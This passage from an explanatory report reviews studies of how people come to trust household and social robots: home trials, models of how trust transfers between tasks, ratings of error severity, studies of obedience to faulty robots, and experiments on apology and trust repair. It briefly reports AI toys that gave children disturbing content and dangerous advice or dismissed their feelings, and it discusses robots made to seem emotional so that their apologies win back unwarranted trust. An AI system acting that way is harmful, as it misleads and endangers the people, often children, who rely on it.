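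Toys that use generative AI often fail to do this. Cambridge researchers found that one such toy misunderstood children and reacted inappropriately to their emotions, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it answered with a formal reminder about the rules for interactions. DESIblitz quotes another reply in which the toy called itself "a happy little bot" and changed the subject. The researchers warned that such exchanges could teach children that their feelings are unimportant. The study involved only 14 children. Other toys have had worse problems, and in December 2026 Amazon stopped selling several AI toys for children after tests revealed disturbing content and dangerous advice, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing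 Dangers* (2026).

A child may keep liking a robot that answers badly. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a storytelling robot with ten children aged four to six. The robot sometimes misheard a correct answer and implied that the child was wrong, or said goodbye when the child had asked for another story. Still, eight of the nine children who rated it said they liked or loved it, though only five of the eight who answered a separate question felt that it understood them well. A parent who judged the robot by her child's affection would have missed many of its errors.

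The ninth child, four-year-old Andrew, disliked the robot because "she doesn't want to talk to me". A speech recognition error had kept the robot from telling him another story, and he took this as a rejection. A misunderstanding like this could hurt a child who confides in a robot more than bad advice would.

Parents could often hear ELLA's mistakes, because most sessions took place with a parent or sibling present. But background noise made the mistakes more common, so some families moved the robot from the living room to a bedroom. This probably helped it hear the child while making it harder for parents to overhear what it said. To find out whether a child trusts a robot too much, parents could ask what it told her and whether she plans to act on it. Asking how much she loves it would tell them about her attachment instead.

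### Home trials that last days

Some families lived with Moxie for years, but three home trials of conversational robots published in 2026 lasted about a week or less. *Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of Misty II, a small social robot that could hold open-ended conversations. The third trial used ELLA, which, like Temi, generated its speech with large language models.

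| Robot | What it did | Participants | Time at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temi | Reminded families of chores, bedtimes and screen limits | 8 families | About 4 days |
| Misty II | Talked with children about school and helped with morning routines | 10 families | 6 to 8 days |
| ELLA | Told stories that taught new words | 10 children | 8 days |

These trials can show whether families understand a robot and what first goes wrong with it, but they end long before a household is likely to have a settled routine. Use of Misty's jokes and dances dropped within the week. Families kept up the practical activities better, especially the morning checklist, and many children thought they would keep using them. But a researcher checked the logs every night and updated the robot's settings by hand, and some parents pressed their children to take part, so it is unknown whether the routine would have lasted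 without the upkeep or the pressure.

Three of the eight Temi families said that four days was too short to judge the robot's effect. Even in that time, one robot never left its charging dock, and four others lost time because they failed to dock and their batteries ran out unnoticed. One boy found it funny when Temi mistakenly warned him about screen time while he was reading a book, but it is hard to predict from one mistake in the first week how he would feel after many.

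A short trial also gives a family too little evidence to calibrate its trust. Suppose that each reminder has the same chance $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of seeing $n$ correct reminders in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. A family that has seen no mistakes can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates higher than

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The eight Temi families received 77 reminders, not counting any that came up in conversation, with between two and 25 per family. If all 25 had been correct, the family that received them could have ruled out only error rates above about 11%. The family that received two could have ruled out only rates above 78%, even if both had been correct. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take 299 correct reminders in a row, or about four months at the trial's average of 2.4 per family per day. It could take longer, because errors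 often share a cause, such as a closed door or a noisy room. A family therefore needs months to establish that a robot is reliable, although it can discover within days that one is not.

The owner of a general-purpose robot would need a separate record for each chore, and she might never collect enough evidence about rare chores. A software update could also make part of the old record irrelevant.

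A trial of a few days also cannot show what happens when children lose a robot they have lived with for years. When researchers came to collect Temi after four days, one child already called it a member of the family, but that affection may have little in common with the attachment Moxie's users felt. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes data on these relationships as scarce, although AI toys are already common in bedrooms and daycare centres.

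The Temi trial also introduced a new kind of dependence, because the robot sent some of its pictures and the text of its conversations to language models in the cloud. If a family bought such a robot, it could stop doing much of what it does when either its maker or the model's provider ended its service. Xu and colleagues suggest that researchers could increasingly run open models on their own equipment, mainly to give families more control over their data. If a robot on sale used a model that ran inside the home, companies would also have one less way to switch the robot off remotely.

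## Experiments on which tasks people entrust to a robot

Owners of a general-purpose robot will often have to decide whether to let it try a chore they have never seen it do. Home studies offer little evidence about that decision because nobody controls which successes and failures the owners see. In a laboratory, researchers can show people a robot attempting one task, choose whether it succeeds, and then ask how much they trust it with another.

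### How trust spreads between tasks

For *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Soh, Xie and colleagues recruited 32 people with an average age of 24. The participants watched Fetch, a wheeled research robot with one arm, in a laboratory that resembled a studio flat. The experiment used 12 household tasks. In six, the robot picked up an object (a bottle of soda, a plastic cup, a can of chips, an apple, a glass cup or a lemon) and put it down elsewhere. In the other six, it drove to the table, the door or the living room, avoided obstacles, moved among people or followed somebody.

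Participants first sorted the tasks into four equal groups by type and difficulty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks. Next they watched it either succeed at both or fail at both of two tasks from one group. Finally, they rated their trust in the robot on the same three tasks again. The failures were mild, as the robot only missed the object or drove to the wrong place.

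After the demonstrations, people trusted the robot with an unseen task of the same type about as much as with the task they had watched. The two ratings differed by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. One participant who had seen the robot handle a bottle trusted it with a can of chips because the shapes were similar. Trust also changed for tasks of the other type, but by less. The researchers ran the same experiment with a simulated self-driving car and found a similar pattern.

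The difficulty of a task also affected how people judged the robot. Those who had seen it succeed readily assumed that it could do something easier, and their ratings for the easier task ended about half a point from their ratings for the one they had watched, compared with about two points for a harder task. The paper's text reverses these two averages, but its summary and the results for the car support this reading. After a failure, doubt seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, though that result could be due to chance. One participant reasoned that a robot that could not get around a stationary object would not be able to follow a moving person.

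Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their scores correlated strongly with how much they trusted it to do tasks of the same type and difficulty as the ones they had just watched (0.93 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and much less with how much they trusted it to do tasks of the other type (0.5 to 0.6). An owner who says she trusts her robot may therefore mostly mean that she trusts it to do the kinds of chores she has seen it do.

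Participants each saw only two tasks and had nothing to lose if the robot failed. Sorting the tasks beforehand may also have encouraged them to treat picking things up and driving around as separate abilities. More importantly, the researchers scripted every success and failure, so there was no correct prediction of what the robot could do next. The experiment therefore shows how trust spreads between tasks, but not whether that trust is justified.

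### The trust-transfer model

Many earlier mathematical models gave each person a single number for trust in a robot. Soh and colleagues instead treat trust as a function over tasks, which takes a task and returns a value between 0 and 1. Their model places each task at a point in an abstract space, using the words that describe it, and learns from participants' ratings which tasks belong close together. The similarity of tasks $A$ and $B$ then depends on the distance $d$ between them:

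$$s(A,B) = e^{-d(A,B)^2}$$

Similarity is 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Each task also has a hidden score $f$, which starts lower if the person expects the task to be hard. When she sees the robot succeed at $A$, the score for $A$ rises, and when she sees it fail, the score falls. After a first demonstration, the score for $B$ moves in the same direction, in proportion to the similarity:

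$$\Delta f(B) = s(A,B) \times \Delta f(A)$$

The model then converts each score into trust with the function $\Phi$, which gives the area under a bell curve to the left of the score. A score of 0 gives a trust of 0.5, a very high score gives a trust close to 1, and a very low score gives a trust close to 0. The full model also tracks how unsure the person is and changes the score more after a surprising result than after an expected one.

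Suppose an owner watches her robot carry a plastic cup successfully, and this raises the cup's score by 1. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Task | Similarity to plastic cup | Score before | Score after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a plastic cup | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Carry a glass cup | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Follow a person | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

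Her trust in the robot with a glass cup rises a lot, although she has never seen it touch one, and her trust in it to follow her hardly changes. If she had watched it carry the glass cup instead, and that score had risen by 1, her trust would have ended at 0.79 for the glass cup and 0.90 for the plastic one. Trust therefore spreads more easily from the harder task to the easier one because their starting scores differ, even though the similarity is the same in both directions.

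To test the model, Soh and colleagues hid all the ratings for one household task at a time and predicted them from the rest. Their best version, which adds a small neural network to correct the updates, was off by an average of 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with a single trust number per person was off by 0.195, so accounting for tasks improved the predictions modestly. The benefit could be greater in a home, because each person in the experiment saw only successes or only failures, while an owner may see the robot succeed with the floor and fail with the dishes in the same week.

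Judging how similar tasks are by their wording can also produce implausible predictions. After training, the model predicted that a person who had seen the robot drive around obstacles would trust it to "Navigate to the moon" at a level of 0.83.

### Which mistakes people consider serious

An owner may let a robot do one chore but not another, even if she expects it to fail equally often at both, because one failure would have worse consequences for her. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, asked 50 people aged 19 to 63 to imagine living with a robot and to rate 20 mistakes it might make from 1 (small) to 7 (big).

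| The robot's mistake | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Puts your phone in the toaster instead of charging it | 6.18 |
| Reveals your private information to a visitor | 6.12 |
| Forgets to turn off the cooker | 5.62 |
| Leaves your hamster outside in very cold weather | 5.62 |
| Forgets to remind you of a job interview | 5.60 |
| Puts leftover food in the washing machine | 5.58 |
| Brings a dishwashing tablet instead of paracetamol | 5.28 |
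| Plays loud music when you have just fallen asleep | 4.70 |
| Brings vinegar instead of water | 4.54 |
| Burns your T-shirt while ironing | 4.44 |
| Heats up juice you wanted cold | 4.40 |
| Brings salt instead of sugar | 4.14 |
| Spills coffee on the carpet | 4.08 |
| Brings an orange instead of coffee | 4.04 |
| Knocks over and breaks a beautiful vase | 3.90 |
| Brings you the rubbish during dinner with friends | 3.34 |
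| Changes the channel during your favourite show | 2.98 |
| Shows the news on a screen facing away from you | 2.96 |
| Puts your drink on the wrong side of the table | 2.56 |
| Brings the wrong puzzle piece | 2.56 |

The ratings only partly follow physical danger. Revealing a secret ranked second, though it causes no physical harm. Swapping a painkiller for a dishwashing tablet could poison someone, but people rated it slightly below putting food in the washing machine. Small differences in the ranking mean little because people disagreed widely. Sixteen of the 20 mistakes, including revealing a secret, received both the lowest and the highest possible rating.

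The broad order of severity seems fairly stable. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues report that 154 other people rated a selection of the mistakes similarly, except that the rating for food in the washing machine fell to 4.49. *Human Perceptions of the Severity of Domestic Robot Errors* (2017), which first presented the questionnaire, found no significant differences by age or gender. Members of a household may still disagree about which mistakes matter, and they would have to ask each other to find out.

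When the researchers invited people to describe small errors in their own words, about half responded, and 60% of those said that small errors were ones that could be reversed or that the robot could take care of. Their ratings did not strictly follow this rule. They rated breaking a vase, which can't be undone, as less severe than bringing an orange instead of coffee. The vase was imaginary, though, and an owner might feel differently about one with sentimental value.

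### Reasons for withholding a chore

*Why Automate This?* (2025) points out that a ranking of the activities people want robots to do does not explain their reasons. Such a ranking also does not explain why they keep other chores for themselves. An owner who won't let her robot cook may expect it to burn the food, fear a fire, dislike having its camera in the kitchen or enjoy cooking. A better robot would remove only some of these reasons.

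The survey in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) most clearly shows the difference between expecting a robot to fail and fearing the consequences. The researchers showed 21 people a video of a household robot, described four ways of controlling it and asked them to rank these for six tasks. The robot could act on its own, learn from the user's demonstrations, follow the user's remote control, or be steered by a remote operator, a professional who sees through its cameras.

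For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred a robot that acted on its own or one they had taught. For fetching prescribed medicine or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous version was the least popular. Fetching medicine and fetching mail require similar movements, so the difference probably comes from the consequences of the robot bringing the wrong thing. One participant wrote, "I only trust myself here." People also wanted to be more involved when a robot helped them than when a person did.

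Whether someone can undo a mistake is separate from how much harm it does. A robot that puts every book on the wrong shelf creates hours of work but no permanent loss, while one that throws away a child's drawing destroys something that can't be replaced. In *Towards Natural Language Environment*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 52 people clean a virtual flat in groups of four, with one person playing the human and three playing robots. The players with robot arms put toys away without asking for help, but sometimes checked with others before throwing out rubbish. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising rubbish. The players may also have checked because throwing out a toy by mistake would be harder to put right than putting it in the wrong box.

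In interviews afterwards, participants generally trusted robots with basic or repetitive chores but were wary of giving them full autonomy over complex or personal ones. Many of their doubts were about whether the robot would know their preferences and habits. One compared a robot to a new roommate who does not yet know your routine, and another feared that it would put away things she was still using. These participants still expected failures, but ones caused by the robot not knowing what they wanted. Telling the robot their preferences could reduce such failures, but making it better at gripping plates would not. Several participants wanted a robot to start with limited autonomy and earn more as it learned their habits.

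Privacy concerns can stop people from giving a robot a chore, even one it would do perfectly. One of Liu and colleagues' participants said she would feel watched if robots entered her bedroom and handled her personal items. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, more than a third of participants raised security or trust concerns about chores involving the plants and the mail, such as a remote operator seeing their packages or address. People may worry more about others' privacy than their own. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), most respondents had few or no privacy concerns about buying a social robot for their own use, but most were concerned about children using one, and some wondered what a housemate could learn from a shared robot.

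*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker role for privacy in a survey of 289 American adults about software agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or managing subscriptions. Privacy concerns did not predict how much people wanted to automate a task after the researchers accounted for other factors, including trust. People who worry about privacy may also trust the agent less, in which case the trust ratings would already reflect the worry. The result may also not apply to household robots, which can carry cameras into private rooms such as bedrooms.

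Wheeler and colleagues found that people were less willing to automate a task if they thought this would make it less fulfilling. That reason probably applies to housework too, at least for people who like cooking or gardening. It would remain even if the robot never made a mistake. Care for relatives may involve a similar motive. When Yang and colleagues asked about playing board games with an ill mother, most participants preferred to control the robot themselves, and some thought she would feel less lonely if a person controlled it.

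People also value control for its own sake, and their sense of control depends on who taught the robot as well as on how much it does by itself. Based on participants' ratings, Yang and colleagues' statistical model predicts a sense of control of 3.4 out of 5 for a robot the user steers, 2.5 for one that acts alone after the user has taught it, and 1.5 for one that acts alone using the manufacturer's program. Owners might therefore be more willing to hand over a chore if they had taught the robot to do it, even if it performed no better.

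None of the people who gave these answers had to live with the robot they were judging. The participants in the studies by Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues were all under 35, and Wheeler and colleagues asked only about software. What people say they want may also differ from what they do. Most participants in the virtual flat said they preferred to be in charge, yet the human player led the coordination in only three of the 13 groups. The robot players led in five, and the lead was shared in the rest. But the robots were played by people with ordinary common sense, so a household might be slower to follow a real one.

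### Whether the robot's skills spread in the same way

An owner who has watched her robot fold towels will probably trust it more with shirts, because both jobs are folding. Whether that trust is justified depends on how the robot works. Many general-purpose robots may soon rely on a robot foundation model, a learned controller that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Such a controller tends to do well when a task resembles its training examples in ways that affect those movements. A towel is a flat rectangle, while a shirt has sleeves and a collar and may be inside out, so folding many towels well could be poor evidence that the robot can fold shirts.

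Trusting a robot with a task because it has done a harder one may be riskier than the reverse, because it feels safer. *GHOST* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations of folding shirts and baby onesies. For its tests, the researchers classed towels as an entirely new category and supplied demonstrations by people for them. But an owner would probably see towels as the easier job, and Soh and colleagues found that trust spreads most readily to easier tasks, so she might well leave the room the first time the robot folded a towel.

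Robots' skills transfer to some extent. *RoboDemo* (2026) reports that, after a human demonstration, a learned controller folded a box in 47.5% of attempts, though its training had left out that task. This is impressive for a new task, but an owner who assumed that the robot could fold boxes because it folded other things would have seen it fail about half the time.

In the trust-transfer model, the similarity $s(A,B)$ that the owner sees between two tasks may be higher than the real overlap between the skills they need. One success will then lead her to overtrust the robot with the second task, and one failure may lead her to undertrust it with a task it could do. She can also underestimate the overlap. Putting a can in a basket and clearing toys off the floor may look like different chores but need much the same grip, so she might ignore useful evidence.

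Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without robotics training judge a robot on a task they have not seen it do. In an online study with 112 participants and 16 tasks, they showed people different combinations of success rates and descriptions of typical failures, taken from real robot tests of the requested task or a similar one. People trusted the robot more when its success rate was higher, as experts would expect. They also wanted both the robot's actual record on related tasks and its own estimate for the new task. An example in the paper shows why a record on a related task may not be enough. The robot succeeded 20% of the time at moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, but 80% of the time at a similar task. Each rate comes from only five attempts, so chance could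 explain much of the gap.

To choose the similar task, Sheidlower and colleagues tried comparing the wording of the tasks by computer, but got more consistent results when three members of their laboratory watched videos of successes and failures and judged which skills each task required. An owner who asks for a new chore can usually judge its similarity only from its name.

Participants also valued the descriptions of failures, from which an owner can learn more about a new chore than from a success rate. One robot failed to put a can in the refrigerator because it stopped after picking the can up. If a robot usually fails this way, its owner has less reason to worry about letting it carry glasses than if it usually drops things.

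## Experiments on robot mistakes, obedience and apology

Home studies seldom capture the moment after a robot breaks a glass, when its owner has to decide whether to let it carry another, because nobody knows when a robot will fail and researchers are rarely in the room when it does. In an experiment, researchers can choose when the robot fails and ask about trust a minute later. They can also test trust repair, which is anything a robot or its maker does after a failure to restore trust, such as apologising or explaining what went wrong.

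### Odd requests from a faulty robot

For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), 40 people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a realistic home setting. In the scenario, they were visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out, so they dealt with the friend's robot instead. For some participants, the robot did what they selected and drove smoothly to its destination. For the others, it sometimes carried out the wrong selection or set off in the wrong direction.

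The robot then made four unusual requests. It asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the password to the friend's account.

People who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) reports that more than half of the participants followed requests such as the one about the plant. Their willingness depended on whether the effects of a request could be undone. The study was small, so the faults may have reduced obedience somewhat without the researchers detecting it. If the two groups were equal in size, their compliance rates would have had to differ by roughly 30 percentage points to be distinguishable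 from chance.

A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), sorted participants' explanations for what they had done. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) described following instructions on a kind of "autopilot", without questioning them. Eight mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment, and six expressed regret. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and a few brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. Much of the obedience may therefore have been to the university rather than to the robot. Unlike a visitor who pours juice into a real friend's plant and has to explain it to the friend, these participants could assume that somebody had approved the scene.

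### Why ratings and behaviour can disagree

The faults lowered people's trust in the robot as measured by the questionnaires, but their behaviour gave little sign that they had noticed the faults. A low trust score shows that a person has doubts, not that she will act on them. For instance, the falling usefulness ratings in the Swiss Roomba study don't show whether anybody had begun to watch the robot more closely. A manufacturer whose customers say they distrust their robot's cooking can't assume that they check the hob afterwards.

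Compliance is also an imperfect measure of trust. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often use it as one, and that participants, when asked, typically agree that they complied because they trusted the system. But most of the participants in Hertfordshire gave other reasons. In one of the studies in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023), participants tended to comply more with a robot's recommendations as the session went on, even though the robot made five mistakes, two of which the researchers class as deadly. Participants may have become used to accepting the recommendations.

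At home, the owner usually gives the instructions, so findings about people obeying robots do not transfer directly to letting a robot do a chore. They are more relevant to a general-purpose robot that asks for things, such as permission to throw out a carton or help moving a chair. If the owner approves such requests without thinking, her approval offers little protection, even if she would give the robot a low score on a trust questionnaire.

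### When a robot contradicts a person's memory

People find it harder to refuse a robot that might be right. *Who Should I Believe?*, the study of a family healthcare robot, showed 176 people a video filmed from the point of view of a user coming home. The robot announces that it is four o'clock and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers it being due at five. Asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose four o'clock and 53 chose five, so 68% of those who picked one of the two times sided with the robot.

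In half of the videos, the robot backed up its claim with a record showing that someone had changed the schedule from an iPad using the family's shared account. Participants who saw the record were less likely to think the user had made a mistake, such as misremembering the time (22%, compared with 50% of those who did not see it), and more likely to think another person had changed the information (35%, compared with 5%). Of those who saw the record, 63% sided with the robot, compared with 73% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

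The researchers see a tendency towards overtrust, but the video never establishes who is right. A robot that keeps a written schedule may well be more reliable than somebody's memory, so siding with it is not necessarily overtrust. Better evidence comes from participants who followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or interference by someone else, because they had a reason to doubt that particular reminder. Only nine participants chose "other", the option that would have covered checking the prescription.

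Participants in this study did not have to take any pills, and people might be more careful with their own medication. The scenario is still realistic for a general-purpose robot that takes instructions from a whole family. An owner who trusts such a robot to keep a schedule is also trusting everyone who can edit the schedule, including a child playing with the settings.

### An apology from a four-legged robot

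*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a Virginia Tech study published in December 2025, tracked people's trust in a robot as it succeeded, failed and apologized. Thirty students, 23 of them men, worked with a four-legged robot fitted with an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one construction task, the robot delivered foam bricks for a wall the participant was building. In the other, it went to the storage area, counted the remaining bricks and reported the number.

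In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a glad face. It then failed, as the researchers had planned, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust after each of these events and again after a short pause for reflection, making four ratings per task.

| Moment | Trust, delivering bricks (0–100) | Trust, counting bricks (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
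| Before meeting the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The researchers measure recovery as the share of the lost trust that came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{T_{\text{apology}} - T_{\text{failure}}}{T_{\text{success}} - T_{\text{failure}}}$$

For the deliveries this is 8.6 of 19.5 points (44%), and for the counting it is 7.7 of 20.1 points (38%). The percentages depend on the starting point. In the delivery task, trust after the apology was back to its level before people met the robot, so the trust still missing was the amount they had gained from a single success.

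Some parts of trust recovered much better than others. After the failed delivery, the rating for whether the robot met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. Ratings of competence and consistency as a group fell from the 70s to the low 50s, and the apology brought them back only to the low 60s. Ratings of warmth and interaction fell less, to the mid-60s, and returned to the high 70s after the apology, higher than before people met the robot. Ratings of its autonomy and decisions changed least. In the counting task, even warmth recovered only partly. Participants mostly found the robot pleasant but remained unsure that it could do the job. The warmth ratings included whether the robot communicated effectively, so an apology could raise them simply by being clear.

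Every participant received the apology, which is the study's main weakness. Trust might have risen after the failure without it, as the surprise wore off or because people guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The apology also came with a sad face and a request for another chance, so it is unclear which of the three helped.

Participants' responses seemed to depend on their age and their attitude to robots, though the groups were tiny. The effect of the apology faded quickly among the 12 participants aged 18 to 24 but lasted among the eight aged 25 to 30. The five people with the most favourable attitudes to robots lost little trust after a failure, and the apology did not raise their trust. If families are similar, an apology would make the least difference to the family member who already liked the robot most.

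An owner probably would not care how well her robot delivered foam bricks, but both tasks in the experiment have household equivalents. She can see at once that the robot has brought the wrong cup, but if it wrongly reports that the back door is locked, she has to check the door to find the mistake, which may otherwise stay hidden until it matters. In the experiment, people learned of both failures straight away.

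### Repeated failures

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, at the University of Michigan, have studied what happens when a robot keeps failing. In their experiments, a robot picks boxes in a virtual warehouse and participants check the serial numbers. In *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), the robot gets three out of ten boxes wrong, at evenly spaced points. After each error it apologises, denies the mistake, explains it, promises to do better or stays silent, depending on the group. The denial is "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." The explanation is little more than an admission that the serial number was wrong.

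In the best-known study, *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated errors. None of its four responses fully restored its overall trustworthiness or people's belief in its ability and integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore the belief that the robot meant well, while denials were consistently the least effective. Similarly, the four-legged robot's apology improved people's opinion of its manner more than of its competence. Robert suggests in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) that people who have lost trust may try to work around the robot, which leaves it no chance to show that it has improved.

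An incomplete recovery may be exactly what a sensible person should report. Imagine a participant who expects the robot to get nine boxes in ten right, and who is as sure of this as if she had watched it pick ten boxes already. After seeing it get seven of the next ten right, she should expect a success rate of

$$\frac{9 + 7}{10 + 10} = 80\%$$

An apology gives her no reason to raise that figure. An explanation could give her one if it identified a fault that somebody had since fixed, but "that was the wrong serial number" doesn't do that. Bringing her back to 90% would have made her trust less well calibrated.

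Whether each new apology works worse than the last is less certain. Esterwood and Robert expected this decline in their 2022 experiment, but the type of response made no reliable difference after any single error, perhaps because each group had only 20 people. Attitudes mattered most after the second error, when promises worked better for people who liked the idea of working with robots. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports an experiment with 400 people, in which apologies and denials worked better for participants who thought the robot could have feelings, and remained effective for them over all three errors.

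That finding could tempt a manufacturer to make its robot seem to have feelings. Esterwood and Robert warn that this may amount to deception, and that a convincing apology from a robot that cannot do better will lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. The danger would be greater with a general-purpose robot, which might sound just as sincere when apologising for a mistake it will make every week as for one it will never repeat.

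Their later analysis covered 22 trust-repair studies with 3,763 participants. It included only studies that compared a repair attempt with no attempt, a comparison missing from the experiment with the four-legged robot. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). Some of the 44% and 38% recovery at Virginia Tech would therefore probably have happened without an apology.

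### When the robot apologises, and for what

One reason for the weak average may be that robots often apologise at the wrong moment. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports that in earlier experiments a single mistake could cause a large loss of trust. The same group studied timing in a simulated office, where a robot made mistakes while leading people to a meeting room and then offered guidance in an emergency. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) again found that a delayed message repaired trust better than an early one. People's attention also strongly influenced whether they followed the robot. When an apology comes shortly before the next decision, people probably remember it better and are more likely to be listening.

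In the same study, people's choices looked close to random when there was no emergency. Waiting may therefore help only in urgent situations, and few household chores are urgent. Either way, a robot that drops a glass should tell its owner about the shards at once, but it could save a longer explanation for the next time she asks it to carry something.

The reason given for a failure matters, as does the timing of the response. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compared explanations that attributed a failure to an error or to a choice. An error explanation restored all the measured dimensions of trustworthiness. A choice explanation restored only the belief in the partner's ability, and this held whether the partner was a person or a robot. An owner may forgive a robot that left the dishes because its gripper slipped, but if it left them because its maker had set it to save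 battery, she has reason to doubt that it serves her interests.

Two other experiments from 2025 had similar results. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, failures of integrity mainly reduced moral trust, while failures of competence reduced trust in performance. Denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes*, after a robot failed repeatedly, compensation restored trust and willingness to work with it better than other responses did. Unlike an apology, compensation reduces the owner's loss. At home, a robot might clean up coffee it spilled, or its maker might pay for a shirt it scorched.

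There is much less evidence on severe failures. The people who rated imaginary mistakes for Rossi and colleagues could say which seemed worst, but they had not experienced losses such as that of a phone or a pet. Morales, Carter and colleagues had participants watch a real robot pack groceries in ways that seemed to damage property or threaten a person, because researchers knew little about how people react to such behaviour. Small mistakes may also add up. Salem and colleagues cite an argument from research on people's trust in computers that many small errors can do more lasting damage than one large error. A general-purpose robot could easily make one minor mistake in each of many chores, and its owner might lose trust in it for all of them even if no single chore went badly.

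A robot's manner can also affect trust when its performance stays the same. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people solved puzzles with a talking robot that worked without hidden human control. People trusted the robot more when it offered encouragement and help unprompted than when it only answered questions, although the two groups did not differ reliably in accuracy. The advantage shrank when the robot had trouble understanding speech. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025), participants first searched for clues with a robot and then heard its recommended answers to a reasoning test, without learning which answers were right. Owners often don't learn whether a robot was right either, for instance when an attentive robot tells them that fish is still fresh.

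### Minutes in a laboratory and months at home

All these experiments lasted at most a couple of hours. In the warehouse sessions, the robot failed three times in 15 to 25 minutes. A household robot might fail three times in a season, with dozens of successes in between. Participants also knew they would never see the robot again, so they had little to gain from learning what it was good at.

Longer sessions would solve only part of the problem. Salem and colleagues point out that an ethics board is unlikely to approve a truly risky experiment, and that participants may feel safe even when a robot seems dangerous, because they know a university is responsible for it. They ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one mistake with severe consequences. Experiments of this kind cannot show that, and nor can the home studies, since none lasted two years. Few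 of the participants resembled the people who might need a robot most. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), which tested errors by a robot that feeds people, is unusual in including nine residents of an independent living facility, whose average age was 82.

The home studies support the finding that people's ratings of a robot can differ from how they behave towards it, but they suggest reasons other than obedience. One of Hobbit's users needed help picking things up and asked it 272 times, although it nearly always failed. Jessica rejected a telepresence robot but kept attending sessions with it because she was paid. People at home were sometimes less obedient than the visitors to the Robot House. Hobbit's users often cancelled what it was doing when it left its charger on its own, even when it was working properly. The automatic obedience that Salem and colleagues observed may occur mostly during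 short visits to somebody else's robot.

Repeated failure damages trust at home too. The Atlanta woman's household was satisfied with how its Roomba cleaned but still gave it up after five months of breakdowns, and Hobbit's users came to describe it as unreliable. There is less evidence from homes for a sharp fall in trust after a single mistake. In their first month, Atlanta households put up with a broken mirror and damaged furniture because they wrongly believed that the robot was still learning. This belief worked like an explanation that they had supplied themselves.

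None of the home studies tested whether an apology restores trust. The closest any came was the Hobbit trial, in which the robot switched to a friendlier manner halfway through its stay and people's ratings of it did not change. Hobbit's users also had a contact person who could send a technician. This kind of help can fix the fault as well as improve the owner's opinion of the robot, but researchers have not compared it with an apology from the robot.

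## Home robots that leaked images or were hacked

Robot vacuums from iRobot, Ecovacs and DJI have exposed households to strangers through their cameras. The people in the room may notice nothing when this happens, because the robot cleans as well as before. In the trust-repair experiments, by contrast, participants either saw the robot fail or heard about it soon afterwards.

### Pictures from test Roombas

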